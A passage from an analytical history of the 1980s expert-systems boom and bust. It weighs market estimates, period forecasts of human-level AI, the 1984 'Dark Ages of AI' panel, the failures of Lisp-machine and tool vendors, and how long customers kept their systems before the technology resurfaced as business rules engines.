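Adding these categories together creates a further problem, because they overlap. Suppose an insurance company builds one expert system in 1985. The first two prices below come from INPUT, and the other amounts are invented:

- $30,000 for a workstation
- $60,000 for a KEE licence, half of it for training and support
- $100,000 for outside consultants
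- $110,000 for the insurer's own staff

The insurer has spent $300,000, and it later announces that the program saves $500,000 a year. One analyst records $30,000 of hardware sales, a second records $60,000 of tool sales, and a third records $100,000 of consulting. A survey of corporate AI budgets records the full $300,000, which includes the other three amounts. A magazine reports the $500,000. Adding all five figures gives $990,000 for one program that handles one kind of insurance, more than three times what the insurer spent.

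The insurer's staff might instead have written the same rules with a cheap shell on a computer the company already owned. The program could have worked just as well, but vendors would have earned a few hundred dollars rather than $190,000.

### Which figures could have tracked capability?

Hardware sales could not reliably measure performance, since they changed with the price of workstations and with which computers customers already had. Defence contracts and corporate budgets mainly reflected what buyers hoped AI would do. Savings were a closer measure, but they depended on how expensive the customer's problem had been, as with XCON.

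A company could buy a tool long before it had a working system, so tool sales don't show how many systems worked, although a tool that made it easier to build good ones should have attracted more buyers. White (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, presented INPUT's interviews with 40 users, mainly in finance. Only 43 percent of their applications were in production, and more of those were in production testing than in full use. In 95 percent of the sample, no end users were building or changing the systems, and White called end-user development "a fiction", though DuPont's employees were evidently an exception.

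The split between products and labour would have been more informative. If shells had been getting more general, customers should have needed less custom work for each new system, and consulting should have shrunk relative to tool sales. INPUT forecast hardly any such change: the market would grow almost eightfold between 1985 and 1990, while the share going to professional services would slip only from 59 to 56 percent. Harmon's table could not have revealed a change, because he applied the same 30 percent to every year. Carnegie Group's drop from 90 to 70 percent custom work is consistent with more general shells, but a company can also get there by selling more tools while each project takes as much labour as before. Consulting can also shrink because customers' own employees take over the work, even if the work takes just as much labour.

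Sales of ready-made expert systems would have been worth tracking too, since the vendor does not rebuild the program for each buyer. Harmon reported that the first companies to try this had failed, and he did not estimate the sales of those that followed. He admired Ask Dan, a program that helped people prepare their tax returns. It could be mass-marketed because its buyers all faced the same tax forms, so nobody had to interview a new specialist for each customer. Sales of a million copies would have been evidence that the program was excellent at tax preparation, but very little evidence of what expert systems could do in other fields.

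None of these market estimates includes the labour needed to enter each new field, which would have been a better sign of generality. Comparing that labour from year to year would have required counting the customer's own staff and holding every system to the same standard of reliability.

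## Did people in the 1980s take commercial success as a sign of general progress?

Most market forecasts of the mid-1980s were far too high. Most of the evidence suggests that people saw a few profitable expert systems and expected a great many more. In the usual story of the AI winter, people instead saw narrow programs succeed and concluded that machines with broad, human-like abilities were close, but those machines failed to arrive.

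### Forecasts of human-level machines

Muehlhauser (2016) looked into this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust predictions about AI. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many well-known predictions to read them in context. He focused on predictions of human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

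Muehlhauser concluded that hype of this kind peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1967, for example, Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Researchers knew that such predictions had failed, and by the mid-1970s most had learned to avoid them. Muehlhauser judged that when excitement returned in the early 1980s, it was mainly about narrow programs that could make money, although he called the evidence mixed. He quotes Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI and recalled thinking at the time that broad AI might still be many years away, but that programs that captured an expert's decisions on narrow tasks suddenly seemed within reach.

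Muehlhauser also used an existing collection of 65 forecasts by individuals. It contains only three predictions of human-level machine intelligence published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer power to the point where machines would match it, a calculation that did not depend on sales of expert systems.

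Three forecasts in two decades are weak evidence, and the collection has gaps. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, compiled it, and 46 of the 65 forecasts come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that it had missed. He knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when human-level machines would arrive, and his own reading concentrated on the field's early years. Corporate managers and venture capitalists also had little reason to publish dated predictions about machine intelligence, so published forecasts reveal little about what they believed.

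### Salesmen, scientists and the press

Johnson (1984) reported in *Machinery of the Mind* that more than 3,000 people, two thirds of them from outside universities, attended the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, compared with about 800 at the first meeting in 1980. One company wrote in its brochure, "We've built a better brain," and the association handed out bumper stickers that read "AI: It's for Real". IBM, Xerox and Digital made more modest claims. After touring the exhibition hall, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter complained that the exhibits would make anyone think AI already existed and the only decision left was which machine to run it on.

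Senior researchers were much more cautious. McCarthy told Johnson that the goal was still a program that could do anything intellectual that people can. He thought a brilliant idea might come any day, but that the work could easily take about a century, as long as genetics took to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA. Minsky also spoke of perhaps a hundred years of hard work. Edward Fredkin of MIT was sure that machines would eventually "put us to shame", but he gave Johnson no date. None of the three cited the crowd of exhibitors as a reason to expect human-level machines sooner.

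The business press was less consistent. In 1982 Business Week said the world was at the threshold of a second computer age, and by 1984 it had run a headline saying that AI was here. Fortune opened a 1982 article by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but most of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. Muehlhauser, who quotes the article at length, suspects the opening was only meant to catch readers' attention.

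The same article warned against the "first-step fallacy" of seeing a simple program work and concluding that a useful thinking machine will follow. The usual obstacle to the next step was combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each of three stages has 1,000 sequences to consider, but with twelve stages it has a trillion. A method that works well on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one. Expert systems mostly avoided this problem, but collecting the knowledge for a new field was expensive.

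Fortune returned to the subject in 1984 and called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering. In the article, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale argued that the systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. If they were right, the boom was partly a delayed effect of old research and falling hardware prices, and a poor guide to how fast AI was advancing in 1984. The article also predicted that expert systems would improve on human experts in only a few, very specialized applications. After their first paragraphs, both articles gave readers reason to have fairly low expectations.

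### What the promoters predicted

Some promoters promised machines with broad intelligence. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's government-backed plan to build a new kind of computer. Feigenbaum had by then co-founded two companies that sold expert-system software and services. In a magazine extract, *The fifth generation*, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) wrote that Japan would give the world these computers, "and those machines are going to be intelligent."

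Feigenbaum and McCorduck described computers, intended for the 1990s and beyond, that would hold conversations in ordinary language and understand speech and pictures. The machines would learn, draw inferences, make decisions and behave in other ways that people had always considered exclusive to human reason. They would also raise the productivity of professionals and clerks by "orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold if taken literally. Much of this described Japanese goals, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the project was more likely to succeed than it might at first seem.

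Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted more of the book's predictions in a hostile review for The New York Review of Books. A robot would bathe and feed old people and never tire of their stories. A newspaper would learn its reader's interests by tracking what made the reader laugh. Within a decade, intelligent weapons could make the smart weapons of 1982 look like wind-up toys. Weizenbaum pointed out that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, and would handle the full range of human problems in the "visible future", an ambition he found just as absurd 25 years later.

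Feigenbaum and McCorduck's main argument was an analogy with cars. They wrote that AI was where the car had been in 1890, when the first automobiles were hand-built and awkward to use, and that Japan intended to improve and mass-produce AI systems as Henry Ford had done with cars. The analogy is a clear example of the first-step fallacy. A car of 1890 could already carry people along a road under its own power, and Ford's cars did the same thing more cheaply and reliably. MYCIN could not learn from experience or hold an ordinary conversation, and mass production would not have given it those abilities.

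They did acknowledge that existing programs reasoned only "in some limited sense" and that the plan depended on major new developments. Computers now converse and understand speech and pictures, but they learned to do so from large amounts of data, decades after the Japanese project's target date.

*The Fifth Generation* argued from narrow programs to general intelligence, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck could hardly have based that argument on revenue, because expert systems earned so little in 1983. If anything, the promises helped produce the revenue. According to the Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a London consultancy's report for its subscribers, the real impetus for large investments in expert systems came from Japan's announcement of its Fifth Generation project in 1981.

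By 1988 the promoters of expert systems had plenty of commercial examples, and they used them to make a more commercial argument. *The Rise of the Expert Company*, by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and H. Penny Nii, had the subtitle *How Visionary Companies Are Using Computers to Make Huge Profits*. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1988) thought the book left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major American corporations worked. A company could accept that claim about business without expecting a machine to reason like a person.

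One of the book's examples was American Express, which had no fixed spending limit on its cards and so had to judge unusual purchases one by one. The Butler Cox report describes how a conventional program approved routine requests and an expert system advised on the exceptions, for which staff had sometimes needed to consult as many as 13 databases. In tests, the expert system made the right decision 96 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the staff. The hardest part of the project was connecting incompatible computers. The system may have been worth a great deal to American Express, but it could only assess credit.

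### The "Dark Ages" panel

At the end of the Austin meeting, five speakers and a moderator discussed whether the boom would end badly. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), is one of the best records of what informed people feared at the height of the excitement. The speakers mostly discussed whether ordinary business projects would disappoint the people who paid for them. Few worried that customers expected human-level machines.

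Drew McDermott, the moderator, described a worst case for the next five years. The American military's self-driving vehicles and Japan's project would fail, every start-up would collapse, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to hide any link with AI. He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but that is roughly what happened. DARPA gave up its vehicle in 1987, and most of the expert-systems business had disappeared by the early 1990s, although some start-ups survived. The renaming had already begun when McDermott spoke. An audience member from a Fortune 50 company said that its small AI group was trying to drop the term "AI" and was moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" to keep expectations down.

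Schank was afraid of what would happen inside big companies such as Schlumberger and Exxon, and thought the press and the public hardly mattered. These companies were setting up AI groups although there were too few trained people to staff them, and many of the recruits had done little more than read a book on AI. He feared that the groups would produce less than their employers expected, that company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and that the government would cut research funding. This could happen without anyone believing in thinking machines, if companies expected a useful program in two years and did not get one.

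Schank also worried that the boom was drawing people away from science. Building products was easier and better paid than running a university laboratory, and new students might come to think that a doctorate meant building another expert system. He said that expectations were in this sense too low, because researchers were behaving as if they had already solved the main problems. He knew he could be called a hypocrite, since he had started companies himself. He also admitted that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years, but he had not managed to do so.

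Schank also told a story about a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought it was terrific that computers could model everything a person knew. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, he replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are." He was ready to put money into the boom because he thought the programs were already general. This is only one anecdote, and Schank told it for laughs, but it shows that at least some investors may have made the mistake that the usual story describes.

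B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said that people had looked at a few working systems and wrongly concluded that harder problems needed only "more of the same", such as 30,000 rules or a faster machine. He blamed an exaggerated faith in simple designs, and said that nobody had worked out which problems those designs could solve. He thought the commercially promising problems needed a lot of knowledge and very little problem-solving, and that a useful product would be about 10 percent AI and 90 percent other things. Instead of an AI winter, he predicted an "AI dusk" in which some techniques would become ordinary software and researchers would get back to research.

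Chandrasekaran was probably closest to right about the technology, since even 30 million rules did not make Cyc a general learner. He was too optimistic about money, as was Ron Ohlander of DARPA, who expected a shakeout among companies but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow.

John McDermott, who had built XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support at all. He went through four expectations that might turn out to be false:

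- **What AI could do.** People had vague, science-fiction ideas about computers in general, but they were cautious about their own work. McDermott often found himself proposing a bigger role for a system than the customer had in mind.
- **How much training it took.** Managers who sent staff on a one-day course would know that they were taking a risk.
- **How often projects would succeed.** Companies would put up with failures as long as a reasonable share of systems proved useful.
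- **How well systems would perform.** Customers who discovered that expert systems made mistakes would learn that the technology had limits, as human experts do.

In each case, he argued, people would become better informed and carry on. Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at Science, had also found that people who believed AI could do anything had low expectations when they discussed particular uses. An audience member objected that much of the money was going to companies whose staff had learned AI from a book and a tutorial, and that those companies did have high expectations.

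In 1983 McDermott had told researchers from Butler Cox that he, too, was concerned that businesses would attempt expert systems before they had qualified staff and end up with unsatisfactory ones. So he and Schank agreed that many projects would fail, but differed over how customers would react. The market's later collapse is only weak evidence for Schank's view, because it does not show that the customers who left were the disappointed ones.

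An audience member also asked whether anyone could name successful expert systems from the last five years apart from R1 (XCON's original name), which was "fast becoming ancient history", and could not see any. McDermott named ACE, CATS1 and the Drilling Advisor, but said he did not know how heavily their owners used them or how much money they saved. He added that Digital had four or five newer systems in more limited use. He predicted that in a few years the list would be much longer and nobody would need to be embarrassed by it.

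He was right about the list. By 1984 investors had put money into about forty AI companies, by Business Week's count, but the person best placed to defend the technology could vouch for few successes outside the company that used his program.

### The same consultancy, four years apart

A year before the panel, the Butler Cox Foundation (1983) had looked for successes and found the same one. In *Expert Systems*, it warned its subscribers, mostly large organisations, that the technology would not revolutionise data processing within five years. By 1987 the consultancy was urging them to act.

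| | 1983 report | 1987 report |
|---|---|---|
| Systems found | 41, of which only R1 had made a genuine commercial impact | More than 200 practical applications, but still only a few with substantial benefits |
| Cost | Usually $1 million or more for a full system | As little as a few hundred dollars for a shell, plus a computer |
| Getting knowledge from specialists | Slow, laborious and costly | Still difficult, with no solution in the short term |
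| Advice | Small experiments for most firms, mainly to learn | Start now on systems for everyday use |

The 1983 advice was sound, but there was some reason for the change of mind. Shells had become cheaper and easier to use, and companies had far more working examples to learn from. But of the 104 subscribers who answered a questionnaire in 1987, only 13 percent had an expert system in operation, while 62 percent had one at the pilot, experimental or development stage. The case for acting quickly depended on most of those unfinished projects becoming useful systems.

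The suppliers' figures were weaker still. Those who answered Butler Cox's survey claimed 4,400 applications, but two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of them. Butler Cox excluded those and counted the other 900. It also reported that nearly a third of the applications contained at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent. That is hard to believe, because XCON had taken seven years to reach 6,200 rules, and a third of 900 would be about 300 systems nearly as large.

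Butler Cox's report mentions a New Scientist headline from December 1986, "Expert systems: the bubble bursts", and an American supplier who thought an AI winter was about to begin. It also mentions that the head of Britain's main AI research programme had lowered his market forecast for 1990. Butler Cox fitted all this into a chart in which a new technology goes through unrealistic enthusiasm, then failures and disappointments, then acceptance. It told its subscribers that several industries had already reached the "window of opportunity", when a firm could gain an advantage over its rivals without too much risk. Many technologies have followed a similar path, but the chart is a poor forecast because it counts disappointment as a normal stage on the way to success. The same failures would appear on it whether or not the technology was about to recover.

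Butler Cox's advice did not depend on machines achieving general intelligence. It noted that clerks and administrators used many of the systems, and that more systems contained the knowledge of technicians and other specialists than that of true experts. It expected expert systems to become "just another facet of business data processing", though it may have overestimated how many firms would benefit.

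### From a few successes to many

Some people did reason from narrow programs to general intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck did so in print and the property developer in conversation, and a few brochures encouraged it. But the leading researchers were talking about a century of work, the three forecasts that gave dates were not based on expert systems, and the advice that businesses paid for was about ordinary software. The more common mistake was to expect that a few successes would soon be followed by many more, which also better explains the inflated market forecasts.

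The number of expert systems did grow quickly, but the number of very valuable ones did not grow as expected. In 1983, one system out of 41 had made a real commercial impact. At the same rate, the 900 applications that Butler Cox counted in 1987 would have included about 22 that matched XCON. The true rate could have been higher, since some of the 41 were research programs not built to make money, or lower, since few companies had a problem as expensive and as well suited to rules as Digital's.

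The two mistakes are also more closely related than they look. Anyone who expected expert systems to pay off across hundreds of industries was assuming that the method was fairly general, even if each program was narrow. A bank that bought a shell because of XCON's success was assuming that lending decisions resembled computer configuration, in that specialists could explain each step and a program would rarely have to undo one. The bank could be wrong about that even if no one there had ever believed in human-level machines.

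## Why did the market collapse, and what did the collapse measure?

The companies that sold AI got into trouble while many of their customers' projects were still unfinished. Johnson and colleagues, analysts at Ovum, wrote that the expert-systems business had been through "a terrible period" in 1987–88. The four best-known American start-ups had all lost money and cut staff, and most of the British pioneers were losing money too. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines and was the biggest company in AI, had done just as badly.

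When the market collapsed, computer makers, tool vendors and customers had different problems, and only some of these came from the limits of expert systems.

### Lisp machines lost to ordinary computers

Lisp programs ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the 1970s and needed more memory than those computers could easily handle, so researchers at MIT designed a computer specially for Lisp. In 1980 two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), set out to sell it. The machine had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools at a time when most screens showed only text. LMI charged about $100,000 for each of its first machines.

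A specialized computer keeps its market only as long as it does its job much better than a general-purpose computer at a similar price. General-purpose chips were improving quickly, and their makers could spread development costs over far more customers. By the mid-1980s a Sun workstation could run Lisp too. Tom Knight, who had helped design the MIT machine, told Phillips that a Symbolics machine was much better to work on but cost about twice as much. Many customers chose the cheaper machine because it was good enough. Symbolics lost those sales, but the customers could still build the same expert systems.

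LMI was the first to fail, while the market was still healthy. It had not made a profit since 1980, although investors had put in $40 million. Texas Instruments, which owned a quarter of the company, grew tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed its design and started selling a rival machine, sometimes at prices LMI could not match. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Customers had spent about $200 million on Lisp machines the year before, so LMI's failure mostly showed that its competitors were stronger.

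Symbolics suffered because it had planned for growth. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles. By 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one, and prices had fallen steeply. Symbolics laid off staff and had trouble subletting the offices. It returned to profit for a while, but filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Xerox had already closed the company it set up to sell its own Lisp machines, and Texas Instruments had dropped its line in 1991.

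By 1999 an ordinary computer, the DEC Alpha, could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of Symbolics' own chips. People could still do everything a Lisp machine had let them do, but they no longer had to buy one.

Hardware prices do not fully explain the collapse, because few businesses wanted to program in Lisp on any computer. If price had been the only obstacle, companies that sold Lisp for ordinary computers should have done well. Lucid was one of these, and although Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard all sold its software, its revenue never went above $5 million. Gold Hill, which sold Lisp for personal computers, shrank from 85 employees at its height to about ten in March 1990.

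Lisp machines had hardly mattered in Britain. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed British projects for the government's Alvey research programme, supported Ovum's view that specialist workstations and their American software had made very little impact on British business. Most British firms used home-grown shells on personal computers, so the fall of Symbolics is almost no evidence about whether their systems worked.

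### Tool vendors lost money in several ways

The trade press called the four leading start-ups the "Gang of Four". Phillips's account of what happened to them does not fit a simple story of boom and bust:

| Company | Trouble | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million | Merged with a supplier of manufacturing systems; profitable by the end of 1994 |
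| IntelliCorp | Made almost $1 million in 1989 on revenue of $22 million, then changed products and lost customers | A sale for $34 million fell through in 1991; moved into other business software |
| Inference | Depended on consulting for all its profit from 1988 to 1990 | Moved into software for call centres |
| Carnegie Group | Had never made a profit by 1989 | Eight profitable quarters by 1992; sold for $35 million in 1998 |

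Carnegie Group was unprofitable throughout the boom and made its first profits in the early 1990s, in the middle of the AI winter. Anyone who judged the state of AI by the company's profits would have concluded that the technology was failing in 1986 and improving in 1991.

Teknowledge's main problem was price. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported that the company lost $6.7 million in one quarter, including restructuring charges, on sales that had fallen 31 percent to $3.8 million. Teknowledge cut 60 of its 200 jobs and closed its direct sales operation. It planned to sell its next tool, Copernicus, for 35 percent of the intended price because cheaper products were pushing prices down. It still had $34 million in working capital and no debt.

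The cheaper products included VP-Expert, which sold for as little as $99, while Teknowledge had launched its smaller shell, M.1, at about $12,000. At a reunion of expert-systems pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Feigenbaum blamed "hubris" for what went wrong. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, said the companies had believed their software was very hard to copy, and then a $99 program appeared that did the same thing. Brian McCune, another pioneer, answered that the companies' real offering was skill in building knowledge bases for hard problems.

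If Feigenbaum was right, revenue fell partly because users could get the same technology for much less. By early 1990 VP-Expert had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools. The cheaper tools were probably worse for large problems, but most customers did not have any.

Other vendors lost sales because of events outside computing. Applied Expert Systems (Apex) sold a program that gave financial advice, and its main client was the insurer Travelers. When Congress changed the tax code in the 1980s, Travelers stopped creating tax shelters and dropped Apex. Apex's annual revenue fell from $8–9 million to $2 million "in a day", according to Phillips. The change must have made some of the program's advice out of date, but the program still applied its rules as well as before.

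Syntelligence sold systems that helped insurers and banks judge risks. Its founder, Peter Hart, recalled at the 2018 meeting that in January 1990 the company had enough cash to last a year without a sale. It then sold nothing for a year. A severe recession had hit financial companies, and their chief executives were refusing all nonessential spending. Hart closed the company in early 1991 and said that neither hype nor an AI winter had anything to do with it. He had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. The lack of sales may also be evidence about the product, since the banks evidently thought they could manage without it.

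Some products may not have been good enough. Palladian Software spent more than $20 million of venture capital on programs that gave business advice. It had priced one of them at $136,000 a copy, but in 1987 it sold that program to Carnegie Group for $30,000 in total. According to an industry history that Phillips quotes, Carnegie could not make the software work. Carnegie moved it to the personal computer and cut the price to $4,000.

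### What customers found difficult

Phillips found that vendors had badly underestimated how much work it took to build an expert system with a shell. The best programmers in leading computer science departments had designed the tools for people like themselves, and a typical corporate computing department could not use the tools without much help. IntelliCorp tried to train its customers through apprenticeships, for which it charged three times the industry average. Even so, its own engineers built most of the successful systems that used its tool, KEE, or worked closely with the people who built them.

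Lisp made the shortage of skilled staff worse. Lisp programmers were rare and expensive, and most companies wanted to use as few programming languages as possible. Lisp also made it hard to connect an expert system to the company's other software. A program that advised on loans needed the customer's payment history, which was in a database that Lisp programs could not read directly. Someone who knew both systems had to write the connection. IntelliCorp did not announce a link between KEE and mainstream databases until 1987, more than three years after KEE came out.

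Vendors who dealt with these problems did not always prosper. Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it would drop Lisp for C, a common business language, and it still lost money. John Price, a former technical marketing director at the tool vendor Neuron Data, thought that an AI product could be really successful only if it ran on personal computers and an ordinary computing department could maintain it. He said most early AI firms had struggled with the personal computer and had never come close to making their products maintainable.

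### What became of the early systems

The vendors' accounts give little evidence of whether customers kept using the systems they had built. Gill studied this directly, drawing the sample from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems. Through a telephone survey, Gill located an important group of these systems and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

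If the losses were steady, roughly one system in five was lost each year. That rate is hard to judge without a similar figure for ordinary business software, which companies also replace. The catalogue may also have favoured systems their owners were proud of, in which case less successful systems probably did worse.

Gill then used both statistics and descriptions of individual cases to work out why so many systems had been short-lived. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain it. Four managerial problems appeared to matter most:

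- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

Phillips describes a project that ended because the company's priorities changed. Northwest Orient, an airline, was developing a program called SeatAdvisor to get the highest possible price for each seat. The airline then merged with Republic Airlines, decided that the project was a distraction, and stopped it before anyone found out how well it would work.

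### Was upkeep really a managerial problem?

Gill's other causes are harder to separate from the technology. Suppose a factory has a program of 500 rules for diagnosing faults, and the engineer who wrote it leaves. Six months later the factory buys new equipment. Nobody is sure how a new rule would affect the existing 500, so nobody adds any. The program starts giving wrong advice, and the technicians stop consulting it. A survey could reasonably record this as a failure to keep a developer, a bad handover or a lack of user acceptance. But if any programmer could have updated the rules, the engineer's departure would have done little harm.

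There is some evidence that rules were this hard to change. *AI memories*, by a former stock analyst, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the technological reasons the industry failed. In a comment below the article, someone who helped move XCON from research into use at Digital writes that when John McDermott added new rules, the program would often start repeating the same steps forever, and it took hours to find out why. The developers eventually gave the rules a kind of clock that forced them to run in a set order. This removed much of the supposed advantage of an expert system, which was that people could add rules and leave the program to decide when to use them.

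That is one person's memory, decades later, of one early system. Ordinary programs are also hard to maintain after their authors leave. Upkeep did not stop XCON from being useful, because Digital was willing to pay for a large maintenance staff. The third of Gill's sample that thrived suggests other companies kept up with maintenance too.

The best reading is probably that the technology made upkeep necessary and managers decided whether to pay for it. Gill's finding is good evidence that many abandoned systems had given satisfactory answers, but much weaker evidence that the technology played no part in their abandonment. A more general system could have read the manual for new equipment and updated itself, so the need to rewrite rules showed a limit of expert systems. That limit had been visible at Digital since 1980, and the market's collapse added little to what people could have learned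 there.

### Two announcements of recovery

Some people who followed the industry closely did not think it was dying. Johnson and colleagues argued in 1988 that a "second wave" had begun, with more working applications and software better suited to ordinary data processing. In 1987, total sales of tools priced at $3,000 to $10,000 had overtaken those of workstation tools priced at $30,000 to $100,000.

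Ovum's best evidence came from banks. In the second quarter of 1988 it contacted 29 banks in the United States and Europe that were leaders in expert systems. It found working systems at 19 and studied 12 in more depth. At least seven of the 12 had started using their systems within the previous year. In mid-1987, by contrast, many of the systems that people called operational had turned out to be still on trial. Banque Hervet in France said its new system had cut the time to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half.

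Ovum had chosen banks that were ahead of the rest, so 19 out of 29 does not represent banks in general. But customers were putting their systems into use in the same months that vendors were reporting losses. A large system took years to build, so some benefits of purchases made in 1985 arrived after the sales boom had ended.

Johnson and colleagues also listed reasons for caution. Too many projects still failed to produce a useful system, the hype had continued, and many vendors were small and financially weak. They expected expert systems to "creep gradually" into ordinary data processing.

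Harmon was more confident. At the start of 1990 he told his newsletter readers that "the AI winter is over". He estimated that vendors' income had risen by about a fifth in 1989, and customers had been growing steadily more confident for three years. He counted several hundred medium-sized and large systems doing important work, and several thousand smaller ones. The weaker vendors had gone or were failing, and he expected the rest to do well in 1990 and even better in 1991 and 1992.

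Harmon thought the mainframe tool vendors Aion and AICorp were in the best position. AICorp went public that June at a valuation of $80 million. Two years later it merged with Aion, and in 1995 a company that sold software for large collections of business data took over the combined firm. By then, Syntelligence had closed, IntelliCorp had made its last profit and Symbolics had gone bankrupt. Harmon was right that Lisp vendors would struggle and that the survivors would turn to consulting, but the prosperous years he expected did not come for most of the companies he followed.

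His mistake is useful to remember because he had better evidence than most people: sales estimates, contacts at the vendors and a record of his own past forecasts, which he checked in print. He still could not tell from a year of rising income whether the market had recovered.

### Did use continue after the vendors failed?

The evidence about users in the 1990s is mixed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, and 97 percent of the papers had appeared since 1986. Most of the published evidence of working systems therefore dates from the last year or so of the boom and from the bust, partly because systems take time to build and write about. The survey counted what people had reported, and Gill's results suggest that many of those systems may not have lasted long.

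*The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of British organisations, found that they made very little use of the technology and that, when they did use it, it was often for routine work. The paper also reports interviews with 12 senior managers, who thought that British firms might lose a competitive advantage by neglecting expert systems. The managers' view is consistent with firms having passed up good uses for the technology, although managers often say that their firms should do more with a new technology.

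### The same rules under other names

Some of the apparent decline was a change of vocabulary. Customers had heard so many exaggerated promises that the term AI put them off, and by 1988 vendors were presenting their products as practical tools for writing software. Lucid avoided the labels "AI" and "expert systems". Harmon predicted in early 1990 that almost everyone would be saying "knowledge-based systems" by the end of the year, and by September he had renamed his newsletter from Expert Systems Strategies to Intelligent Software Strategies.

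The technology itself moved into other products. A rules engine, which applies a company's if-then rules to its data, is an expert-system shell under another name. Neuron Data was selling "business rules solutions" by the late 1990s, and its technology eventually passed to Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score. Aion's tool also became a product for writing business rules. Butler Cox's 1987 report had a section on the convergence of relational databases and knowledge bases, and databases did acquire rules of their own. A typical one, called a trigger, might create an order for more of an item when its stock falls below 50.

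Alain Rappaport, who co-founded Neuron Data, said in 2018 that programmers could now build an expert system very quickly without necessarily knowing it was one. He also said that a US government agency had used his company's tool to build a program that detected money laundering. He called the program's rules "incredibly simple" and said its users had reported a return of more than a billion dollars. He was hardly a neutral witness, but a simple program could be that valuable if the crimes it found were large enough.

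When companies rename their software, counts of AI adoption based on the name exaggerate both the rise and the fall. Suppose 100 companies in a survey use rule-based programs in 1988, and all of them call the programs expert systems. By 1994, 120 companies use such programs, but only 30 still use the name. A survey that asks about expert systems would show a fall of 70 percent, even though use has risen by 20 percent. The opposite happens in a boom, when companies attach a fashionable name to software they would have bought anyway.

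Much of what survived was the easy part of the technology, so its survival doesn't show that expert systems succeeded after all. A rule that gives regular customers a 5 percent discount uses the same mechanism as MYCIN, but nobody needed to interview a specialist to write it. The vendors had mostly changed their business as well. Phillips listed what had happened to 13 AI companies by 1999, with only three (Palladian, LMI and Symbolics) listed as bankrupt. The others survived independently or as part of larger firms, but many now sold things like customer-service software.

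### Why relational databases lasted

Relational database vendors often sold to the same computing departments as expert-systems vendors, and they faced the same fall in hardware prices and the same recession in 1990. If those pressures had been enough to destroy a market, the database market should have collapsed too.

At the 2018 meeting, the historian Thomas Haigh said that in the early 1980s companies such as Oracle and Informix had to persuade customers that a relational database was worth having. Later, customers knew they needed one and only had to decide which to buy. Haigh asked whether expert systems had ever reached that stage. Rappaport said they had, and Harmon's reports of companies choosing between Aion and AICorp partly support him. But the British survey suggests that many organisations never decided they needed an expert system.

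One likely reason for the difference is that companies already had the data. A firm knows its employees' addresses and its customers' orders, and clerks can update these records as part of their normal work. For an expert system, someone has to get each rule from a specialist, and adding it can change the answer to a case the program used to get right, whereas adding a customer to a database does not change how the software treats existing customers. Cheaper computers also helped database vendors, whose products ran on many kinds of machine, but ruined companies that depended on one expensive kind.

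This comparison is the best reason to think that the technology partly caused the collapse, because the product that required less work from its customers won. Management mistakes and bad luck were common in the 1980s, and a product that was easier to fill and maintain might have survived them.

The high cost of collecting and maintaining knowledge cannot explain the timing of the collapse either, because knowledge was just as expensive to collect in 1984, when sales were growing quickly. Over the next few years, the price of a workstation, the quality of a $99 shell, the tax code, the economy and the patience of investors all changed. A market can fall for reasons like these without any change in what the technology can do. About 25 years after Syntelligence closed, Hart and a former colleague restarted its old program for an intellectual property case, and it still worked.

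## How did the boom and bust steer research money, and did progress follow it?

An expert system that worked in 1987 could still do the same job after its vendor went bankrupt. But research needs continued funding, so the bust could have slowed AI if falling sales cut that funding off.

### How sales helped to win public money

Japan's government started its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent roughly $400 million on it over ten years. Its planners assumed that parallel computers with much faster inference would make knowledge-based programs much more capable.

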